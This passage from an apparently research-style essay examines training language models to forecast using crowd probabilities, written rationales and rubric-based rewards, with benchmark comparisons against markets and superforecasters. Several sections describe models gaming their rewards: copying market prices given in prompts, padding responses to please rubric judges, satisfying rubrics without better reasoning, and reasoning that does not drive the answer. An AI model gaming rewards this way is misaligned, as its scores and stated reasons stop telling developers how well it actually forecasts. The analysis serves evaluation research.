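The filter had a much larger effect on the reasoning. Of 73,632 attempts, 13,253 survived, so the crowd probability helped to remove more than four-fifths of the models' reasoning, even though it came with no rationale. The selection was crude, because an argument that rested on a misread date would survive if its forecast happened to fall in the right range.

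The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent examples and tested the system on 914 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Original GPT-4, no news | 0.206 |
| Original GPT-4 | 0.186 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.183 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | 0.182 |
| Original and fine-tuned GPT-4 combined | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |

Adding the fine-tuned model improved the score by 0.007, about a third as much as adding news did. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.003, so the differences among the fine-tuned versions could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 trained on all 13,253 examples did about as well as the original GPT-4, but it was trained on reasoning from stronger models. Halawi and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on the same forecasts without the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the 0.007 came from the reasoning and how much from the forecasts themselves.

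### Grading reasoning before the outcome is known

Filtering by Brier score has to wait for questions to resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* avoids the wait by having a second language model judge the reasoning. The forecasting model searches the web in stages. At the end of a stage, it writes its current probabilities, evidence and open questions in a notebook and discards the raw search results. The judge grades each stage without knowing the outcome:

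| Part of the rubric | What earns a high grade |
| --- | --- |
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when results repeat |
| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources and not counting copied reports as independent |
| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions and considering the main alternative |
| Probability | Giving a number with a defensible basis and updating in proportion to the evidence |
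| History | Keeping conflicting evidence and uncertainty in the notebook |

Each part has three criteria worth up to two points each. A stage's reward is its total points divided by 30, so 24 points gives 0.8. If the judge finds a serious violation, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1 regardless of the other grades.

The researchers first fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on examples of notebook use, then trained it with the rubric on 680 questions. Neither stage used outcomes. They also trained versions without the notebook, which got one grade for the whole search. These are the Brier scores:

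| Model | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Rubric with PPO, no notebook | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Rubric with GRPO, no notebook | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Fine-tuned to use the notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Same, then rubric with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Same, then rubric with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

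The best version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205, but did not beat the market. The rubric's effect was inconsistent. With PPO, it helped a lot on ForecastBench when the model had a notebook but not at all without one. With GRPO, the gains were larger without the notebook. On 126 questions, an improvement of 0.002 or even 0.015 could easily be due to chance.

The paper argues that outcomes are a slow and noisy reward, but it reports no results from a model trained on outcomes. Its case against them rests partly on an analysis of 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The paper treats this as evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result could count against the rubric, because if the errors didn't affect accuracy, correcting them might not improve it. Thirty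 questions are too few to settle this, and accuracy is a coarse measure of a probability forecast.

The other argument is a theorem. Let V be the expected final reward given everything the model has done so far. Suppose the judge's grade for a stage is

grade = V after the stage − V before the stage

If each grade matches the improvement in the expected score, training on the grades pushes the model in the same average direction as training on the final reward, with less noise. As with soft labels, an expected value replaces a single chance result. This condition is demanding, and the paper doesn't test whether its grades meet it. The rubric measures how careful the research was. An inaccurate judge introduces bias, just as an inaccurate crowd does.

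Crowd probabilities can also influence this training indirectly. Basing a probability on a market price is one of the things the rubric gives credit for, and the model can look prices up. One question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. A trained model started at 4%, then found that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the price on Polymarket was high. It used both to raise its forecast to 95%.

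A model may also learn to satisfy a rubric without reasoning any better. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from long documents, rewards a response for mentioning the key names and facts only if its final answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by listing names from the text. That safeguard isn't available while a forecasting question is still open, because the correct answer isn't known yet. *WorldReasoner* (2026) grades forecasts after resolution by checking how many of the cited sources and identified events turned out to matter. This gives the grader better evidence, but grading again has to wait for questions to resolve.

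### What human forecasters write

Human rationales are another possible source of reasons, although many contain very little. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Good Judgment Project collected 424,764 of them over four seasons. About 175,000 consisted of one of ten short phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463. Half of these had 35 words or fewer, and 77% contained some form of causal reasoning, but only 19% contained statistical reasoning, such as looking up how often similar events had happened.

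Forecasters' written explanations contain information about their skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared explanations by the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters in a dataset from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The better forecasters wrote longer explanations with more numbers and quotations. They also expressed more uncertainty, used less emotional language and wrote more about the past. A language model given only the explanations classified about 70% of forecasters correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% with groups of 1,000, which included more forecasters of average skill.

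Rationales are more useful for identifying accurate forecasters than for identifying accurate individual forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score each rationale for 60 patterns, such as oversimplification or the use of past cases. A combined score had a correlation of 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season but only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Chance limits how well any measure can predict the accuracy of a single forecast, and in a direct comparison, a person's accuracy in the previous season was a slightly worse predictor than the rationale score. Low scores identified bad forecasts fairly well, but among the better rationales, higher scores did little to identify better forecasts. A developer could therefore use such scores to discard weak rationales, but not to find the best ones.

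Even the 0.19 may not come entirely from the reasons. GPT-4o saw the probability beside each rationale, and one of the most influential patterns was whether the two agreed. Human raters in the tournament saw only the text. Their ratings correlated at 0.07 with accuracy and 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. In a separate study with questions from 2025, the combined score reached 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 for human ratings of helpfulness, which also rose with length.

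A model trained to write rationales that people rate highly would therefore probably learn to write long ones. The instructions for the rubric judge forbid rewarding length, but responses grew by 14% with PPO and 24% with GRPO. Some of the extra text may have been useful reasoning.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on human forecasts with one trained on the same forecasts plus the forecasters' rationales. A good version would include a third model, trained with the rationales shuffled among forecasts on the same question. That would show whether any benefit came from the link between each rationale and its forecast or just from extra text about the topic.

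The Good Judgment data could support such a test, but it has only 368 suitable questions. These date from 2011 to 2015, so a current model's training data may include the answers. The 2025 study has 61,796 rationales, but they cover only 24 questions.

The closest evidence comes from outside forecasting. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with rationales before the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Adding rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. Rationales generally helped more on harder tasks.

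Rationales also reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to calibration on 12 tasks. On the five tasks where they improved calibration most, the average calibration error was 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by how often ten sampled answers agreed, so the result may not apply to probabilities that a model states directly.

Rationales should help most on forecasting questions that need several steps, such as combining a base rate with a deadline and an unusual resolution rule. A mathematics problem is hard because it takes many steps, and writing them down leads to the answer. But much of the difficulty in forecasting comes from chance, which reasoning cannot remove.

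*Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) tested rationales as examples in a model's prompt. Human-written rationales sometimes led to worse performance than using none, and model-generated ones often worked better.

### Reasons invented afterwards

A more basic objection is that stated reasons may have little to do with how forecasters reached their numbers. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain those judgments with whatever causes seem plausible. Karvetski and colleagues accept that forecasters' rationales may omit tacit reasoning and include justifications made up afterward. If so, a model trained on rationales may learn how forecasters defend their numbers, which could differ from how they reach them.

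Language models can have the same problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one step at a time from their written reasoning, and by showing them one step on its own. If the answer survives every removal and any one step is enough to recover it, the answer appears not to depend on the reasoning as written. This was true of most of the models, including the general-purpose ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, did much better. On five of six tasks, removing a step changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time.

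These tasks included classifying sentiment and solving arithmetic problems, and the test needs adapting for forecasts. The RAND forecaster gave four reasons to doubt a ceasefire, and if all four are good, removing one should move the forecast by a few points, not overturn it. Xu and colleagues add that unfaithful reasoning is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome when the model writes its reasons.

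The filter that Halawi and colleagues used does nothing to prevent this. It selects arguments by the forecast each one ends with, then changes that forecast, so the model learns, for example, to attach an argument for 20% to a forecast of 25%.

### Why imperfect reasons can still help

For training, it matters more whether a reason helps to predict events than whether it influenced the person who wrote it. A reason can be true about the world even if it misdescribes how the forecaster thought. If the RAND forecaster had gone by instinct and thought of the reasons afterwards, a one-day truce would still have counted as a ceasefire, and a model that learned to check for rules like that would make better forecasts.

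Reasons also make a bare number less ambiguous, as mentioning the planned talks would in the Geneva example. When a forecaster splits a 30% forecast into 5% for a lasting peace and 25% for a sham truce, each part is a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, even if the forecaster worked out the split later. But a mistaken reason can lead a model toward the wrong rule, when training on the number alone could still have let it find a better one in the data.

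The stronger part of the reply is that people can check reasons before the outcome is known. In one case from the rubric study, a trained model forecast a 98% chance that Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a particular week, based on a reported high of $189.33. It later cut the forecast to 45% because only prices after the market's creation counted and a market price favoured "no". The question resolved no. A reader who had the stated reason as well as the 98% would have known to check the date of that high against the market's rule.

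Such checks can miss a reason the model used but didn't write down. A developer can look for one by changing a stated reason and running the forecast again. If the forecast is still 98% without the reported high, it must have depended on something else.

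## Whether a model can become more accurate than its crowd

Given enough data, a model trained on crowd probabilities learns the crowd's expected answer to each kind of question, and that answer contains the crowd's bias. A model that learns only from a crowd's forecasts, with or without rationales, therefore seems able to match the crowd's accuracy but not exceed it.

Both premises are true under ideal conditions, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The crowd's forecast on any one question is its expected answer plus noise, and a model that has learned only the expected answer doesn't reproduce the noise.

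### Noise, missing news and shared bias

A model can become more accurate than its crowd without training on any outcomes if it removes the noise in the crowd's judgments. The earlier example crowd, with five points of bias and ten of noise, has an expected squared error of 0.0125. Without the noise, the model's error is 0.05² = 0.0025. For events with a true probability of 30%, the expected Brier score would be about 0.223 for the crowd and 0.213 for the model.

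This assumes that the model has all the relevant information the crowd had. If the crowd's forecasts also vary because of news that the model hasn't read, averaging removes knowledge along with the noise. Let v be the variance in the true probability that comes from the missing news. With bias b and noise s, the expected squared errors are

crowd: b² + s²

model: b² + v

The model is more accurate only if v is smaller than s².

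| Situation | Crowd's error | Model's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points of bias, 10 of noise | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |
| Same, but the model misses news that typically moves the probability by 10 points | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 points of bias, no noise | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 5 points of bias, no noise, same missing news | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Small crowds have more noise for a model to remove. If people's forecasts scatter by 20 points and are independent, the average of five forecasts is typically off by about nine points, and the average of 1,000 by less than one. Goldberg's formulas fit this pattern, beating most of the individual psychologists but not the average of all 29. A large crowd can still be noisy if its members make the same errors. For example, a misleading headline might make everyone too hopeful about one ceasefire, and a different headline might make everyone too gloomy about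 the next. If such errors cancel out over many questions, a model can learn to avoid them.

The crowd's accuracy still limits the model's when the whole crowd shares a bias, such as political prices that are too close to 50%, because more data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

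Nearly everyone may share a bias about progress in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One surprise is weak evidence of bias, because 5% events do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest it. A model trained on either group's forecasts would learn the same error.

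### Ways past the limit

Outcomes are the obvious remedy for bias that the whole crowd shares. If enough questions of the right kind have resolved, a developer can mix their outcomes into the training target or use past outcomes to correct the crowd's probabilities.

Newer information can also make a model more accurate than the crowd's last recorded forecast, even if the model is no better than the crowd at interpreting news. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared two prices, ten days apart, for each of 3,175 resolved market questions from ForecastBench. The older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the newer ones 0.0767. A model that had learned exactly how the crowd responds to news, and had ten more days of it, could therefore beat the older price by about 0.008. It would only match the crowd's current price, so this advantage is largest on questions that people rarely revisit.

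A model could also become more accurate than its crowd by using more information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Few human forecasters would read that much for one question. A model that has learned from well-researched crowd forecasts could apply the same judgment to a question that only five people have considered, using more evidence than they did.

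### Strong students of weak teachers

Language models also learn a great deal from text before anyone trains them on forecasts, and some of what they learn may contradict the crowd. Imperfect labels might then be enough to teach a model the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, though not on forecasting.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on the correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

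share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a strong model reaches 80% accuracy when trained on correct labels but 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels, then training on the weak labels recovers 50% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's best result.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

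The argument for a limit applies here too. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student fitted to the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and recover none of the gap. The student improved on its supervisor because training was limited, so it learned the task before it learned all the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

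Larger students imitated the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, and errors that were hard to imitate did less harm. This is a worry for forecasting because a crowd's habit of staying too close to 50% on political questions is among the easiest errors to imitate. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the students in their experiments imitated small models' errors, because future models will have learned so much about how people behave.

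"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" added a loss term that rewards the student model for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Those tasks have definite answers, so confidence is usually appropriate. The loss term would need changing for forecasts, because 30% may be the best possible answer to a forecasting question, and a reward for confidence would push the model away from it.

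*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors, including its calibration error. The main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective, so the teacher needs to be well calibrated and the student shouldn't train for too long. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

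In the noisy-crowd example, the model differs from the crowd by ten points of noise, a squared distance of 0.01, and its squared error is lower than the crowd's by exactly 0.01. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the earlier example, where the crowd correctly says 90% or 10% and a model without the news predicts 50%, the squared distance is 0.16 and the model's squared error is higher by 0.16.

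No published experiment seems to have shown that a model trained only on a crowd's probabilities predicted real outcomes more accurately than the crowd. The merger model of Jajal and colleagues beat the market, but it was also trained on outcomes.

### Parity with superforecasters

AI systems now come close to the best human forecasters, whatever they were trained on. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from databases and half from markets and forecasting sites. Its first results, in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), put the leading models roughly level with the median forecast of ordinary members of the public and well behind superforecasters. By October 2025, the best model's Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

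In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores on the benchmark no longer differed significantly from those of superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that the margins of error around many of the scores overlap a good deal, so the results suggest a tie rather than an AI lead.

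Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the human forecasts in the comparison were out of date. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, and the benchmark adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare them with models that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they work. About eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in the company's ordinary work, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

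These are fair objections to the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters at their best. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids the problem of old forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

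| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring gap, based on 99 questions. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in every quarterly contest, a claim these results no longer support. But individual Pros remain hard to beat, and four of the ten outscored every individual bot in the summer.

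Models may not be able to become much more accurate than the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that chance limits how accurate geopolitical forecasts can be and that trained people are already close to that limit. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off around zero. The two results from 2026 fit that prediction, but they would also fit bots that are about to overtake the Pros. It was possible to be more accurate than the market in 2024. On 57 market questions from the July 2024 round, Dominus calculates a Brier score of 0.083 for the superforecasters' median and 0.100 for the market price on the day forecasts were due.

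The argument for a limit is about models trained only on a crowd's probabilities, so parity doesn't refute it. In January 2026, Cassi's system searched the web and combined forecasts from two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its makers did not describe training it on crowd probabilities.

### Copying the price

A further complication is that, on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes the market's price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

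ForecastBench runs its own models with and without the price, and Dominus used these paired runs to measure how much the price helps. The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after an adjustment for question difficulty. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
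| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price in the prompt, copied | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, these models did barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price, they did much better, but their changes to it made their forecasts less accurate overall than the price itself. ForecastBench gives these models no search tools, so their low score without the price shouldn't be taken as typical of the best forecasting systems.

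Dominus then compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The article says the entries were given this price, but the benchmark's scoring rule uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the one they were given. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries scored better than the older price, but Dominus didn't test whether chance could explain those leads.

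Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to a clear win. Before the correction for multiple tests, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that both should be tested separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

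A copied price and an independent forecast can get the same Brier score, so that score doesn't show what a forecast adds to the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, measures this by predicting outcomes first from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together. The forecast's contribution is the improvement in the log score. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 forecasts, a model contributed 0.0012 on average, after a correction for the improvement expected by chance. For individual superforecasters, the average was 0.091. Adding a superforecaster's forecast therefore raised the probability given to what actually happened by about 10% on average, while adding a model's raised it by about 0.1%.

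The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so access to them doesn't explain the difference. But the superforecasters' figure is based on only 23 people and 56 questions from a single round. On those questions, the difference between superforecasters and models was 0.087, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so its true size is very uncertain. The models were mostly ordinary chatbots with standard prompts. Outside entries that could do research contributed somewhat more, though the paper describes that result as fragile.

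Using a market price is legitimate if the goal is an accurate forecast. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if they differ a lot. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But when a system uses the price, a high score on market questions may be partly due to the market's accuracy.

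A system can also make money without being more accurate than the market price on most questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader can skip the thousands of markets where the price looks right, whereas a ForecastBench entry has to forecast every question.

### What an equal crowd can teach

A crowd that is no more accurate than the model has less to teach it, but may still help if the two make different errors. Suppose both are typically seven percentage points from the true probability, an expected squared error of about 0.005. Averaging their forecasts reduces this to about 0.0025 if their errors are unrelated, but doesn't help if they make the same errors. Xu and colleagues make the same point about groups of models, where a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats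 information the group already has.

With enough data, training on the crowd's number alone replaces the model's judgment with the crowd's expected answer rather than producing this average. Suppose the model starts with unbiased errors of about three percentage points and the crowd has a bias of five. Training then raises the model's expected squared error from 0.0009 to 0.0025, even though its training loss improves. The developer would do better to train on a mixture of the model's own forecasts and the crowd's, or on outcomes.

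*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) finds that a model less accurate than its crowd can still improve a forecast that combines the two. The model's corrections were smaller for markets and crowds with more participants, which suggests that those crowds had already used most of the information the model could offer. If so, a model can probably learn more from a busy market than from a thin one.

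Accuracy also differs between crowds, so the limit on a model's accuracy depends on which crowd the developer chooses. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compared Good Judgment's own forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket prices from the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican wins there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races decided on the same day are a small sample, especially because one national polling error can affect them all.

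Copying is a bigger danger in training than on a leaderboard. If the reward is closeness to the market price and the model can search the web, the surest way to earn it is to look the price up. The model would then look excellent on new markets but have no forecast of its own where no market existed. Blocking the exchanges' websites wouldn't be enough, because news reports now quote their odds, as the article about a 44% chance of a Ukraine ceasefire did in its headline. A developer would have to remove such figures from the text the model is given, then test the finished model without any prices. If the reward depends on outcomes instead, copying the price still earns a good reward, but the model can earn more by correcting the price where it is wrong.

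## Unfamiliar questions and questions that never resolve

Forecasting models would be most useful on questions that have no market price or crowd forecast to copy, and those questions often differ from the ones in the training data. Some involve new topics or much longer time horizons. Others, such as what a rejected policy would have done, will never have an observable outcome. Crowd probabilities matter most for questions without outcomes because they may be the only labels available, but these are also the questions where developers are least able to check whether the labels are good.

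### How a question can differ from the training data

A model trained mostly on politics may have to forecast a drug trial. Some of what it learned will still apply. OpenForecaster's calibration carried over to science questions, and Dai and colleagues' calibrator, trained mostly on political questions, improved forecasts on Kalshi questions that were mostly about finance. But the crowd may be biased differently on the new topic. A model that learned caution from political prices would also be cautious on short-term weather questions, where Le found that prices are too extreme. Outcomes on a new topic usually arrive soon enough for a developer to notice such errors.

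A longer horizon can mislead a model even on a familiar topic. Suppose crowds give each of many wars a 5% chance of a ceasefire within three months, and they are right on average. If every war has the same 5% chance each quarter, the chance of a ceasefire within five years is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If half of the wars have a 10% chance each quarter and the rest have none, but nobody can tell which are which, it is

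0.5 × (1 − 0.90²⁰) ≈ 44%

Both cases produce the same three-month labels, and so does the shortcut of giving every ceasefire question 5%. Labels for five-year questions would distinguish them. People can provide those forecasts today, without waiting five years for the outcomes, but few of them have had much feedback on forecasts of that length.

Most of the unresolved Autocast questions that Zou and colleagues proposed to train on would resolve eventually, but some questions never will. No one can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government rejected, and if a catastrophe kills everyone by 2100, no one will be left to record the outcome.

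Ordinary conditional questions can't fill this gap, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain with the example of a mask mandate. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe, with 400,000 deaths, or mild, with 200,000, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% either way. The government imposes one in 80% of severe pandemics and 20% of mild ones. Expected deaths are then

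with a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000

without a mandate: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000

In this example, mandates save 30,000 lives on average, but deaths are 84,000 higher with a mandate than without one. A model trained on the outcomes of questions that begin "if the government mandates masks" would learn the 84,000 increase. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters for expected deaths as things stand, then for expected deaths if the policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. The difference between the two answers is the estimated effect of the policy. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, the second question has no outcome, so human judgment is the only possible label.

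### Labels that record how people disagree

The best evidence on how training on human probabilities affects performance on unfamiliar inputs comes from image recognition. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small, blurry images, about 51 per image. For each image, people chose one of ten categories, such as cat, deer or truck. The researchers then trained eight kinds of neural network, once on the correct category for each image and once on the distribution of people's answers.

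They tested the networks on several sets of new images that differed more and more from the training images. The furthest set contained related animals and objects from outside the original categories, for example gazelles that counted as deer and zebras that counted as horses. These are the averages over the eight networks:

| Test images | Accuracy, correct category | Accuracy, spread of answers | Log loss, correct category | Log loss, spread of answers |
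| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Least similar | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The benefit grew as the images became less familiar, which is encouraging. But on the least similar images, the conventionally trained networks had a log loss above 2.3, which is worse than giving all ten categories equal probability. Much of the improvement in log loss must therefore come from fewer confident mistakes, and any softer labels might have prevented some of those.

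Peterson and colleagues compared other soft labels, but only on images close to the training set and with networks that had already trained on 50,000 ordinary labels. The results varied. For one network, PyramidNet, log loss on new images was 0.38 after further training on correct categories, about 0.35 after training on each image's own spread of human labels, and 0.32 when every image in a category got the same average spread, so in this case the detail about individual images didn't help.

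They also altered images slightly to fool the networks. Training on people's answers roughly halved the log loss under a simple attack and raised accuracy for five of the eight networks. A stronger attack still reduced accuracy to 1%.

Only part of this applies to forecasting. When some people call a dog a cat, the label contains information about which categories look alike, but a crowd probability of 30% for a ceasefire doesn't show which other events resemble it. People also easily recognise a zebra that is unlike the network's training images, whereas an unfamiliar question may be as hard for a forecasting crowd as for the model. Crowd probabilities will probably still prevent some overconfidence on new topics. The image results can't show whether a crowd is right about a question that never resolves, because every test image had a known answer.

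### Scoring people without outcomes

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, so forecasters have no obvious reason to try hard or be honest when a question can't be resolved. Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

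Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say 0, none gains by changing their answer alone, and the same is true of the other two numbers. Suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If the prize is worth the effort and they expect careful people to reach the same answer, their best choice is to do the work too.

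The method therefore assumes that careful research leads people to the same answer, and that this answer is close to the truth. If everyone shares a bias, the method rewards it. It can also discourage people from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering some fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

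Their mathematical model predicts that forecasters will report their own evidence honestly, but it assumes that the forecasters have no shared starting point. Suppose instead that everyone has seen a published estimate of 300,000 deaths and has equally reliable private evidence. Someone whose private evidence points to 400,000 should believe 350,000. If matching the others counts nine times as much as accuracy and everyone reasons the same way, that person's best answer is only about 309,000. The more the reward depends on agreement, the closer the forecasts stay to what everyone already knew.

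Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions on topics like the weather and COVID-19 cases a few weeks later. They told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) that prizes would depend on how close their answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that winners would be chosen at random. On the main measure, a standardised error for which lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51).

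That is good evidence that people try about as hard to match experts as to match reality. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody's reward depends on an outcome.

In a second study, closer to real use, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were much too low. They were 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement on the policies doesn't show that they were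 right, because both could have made the same mistake.

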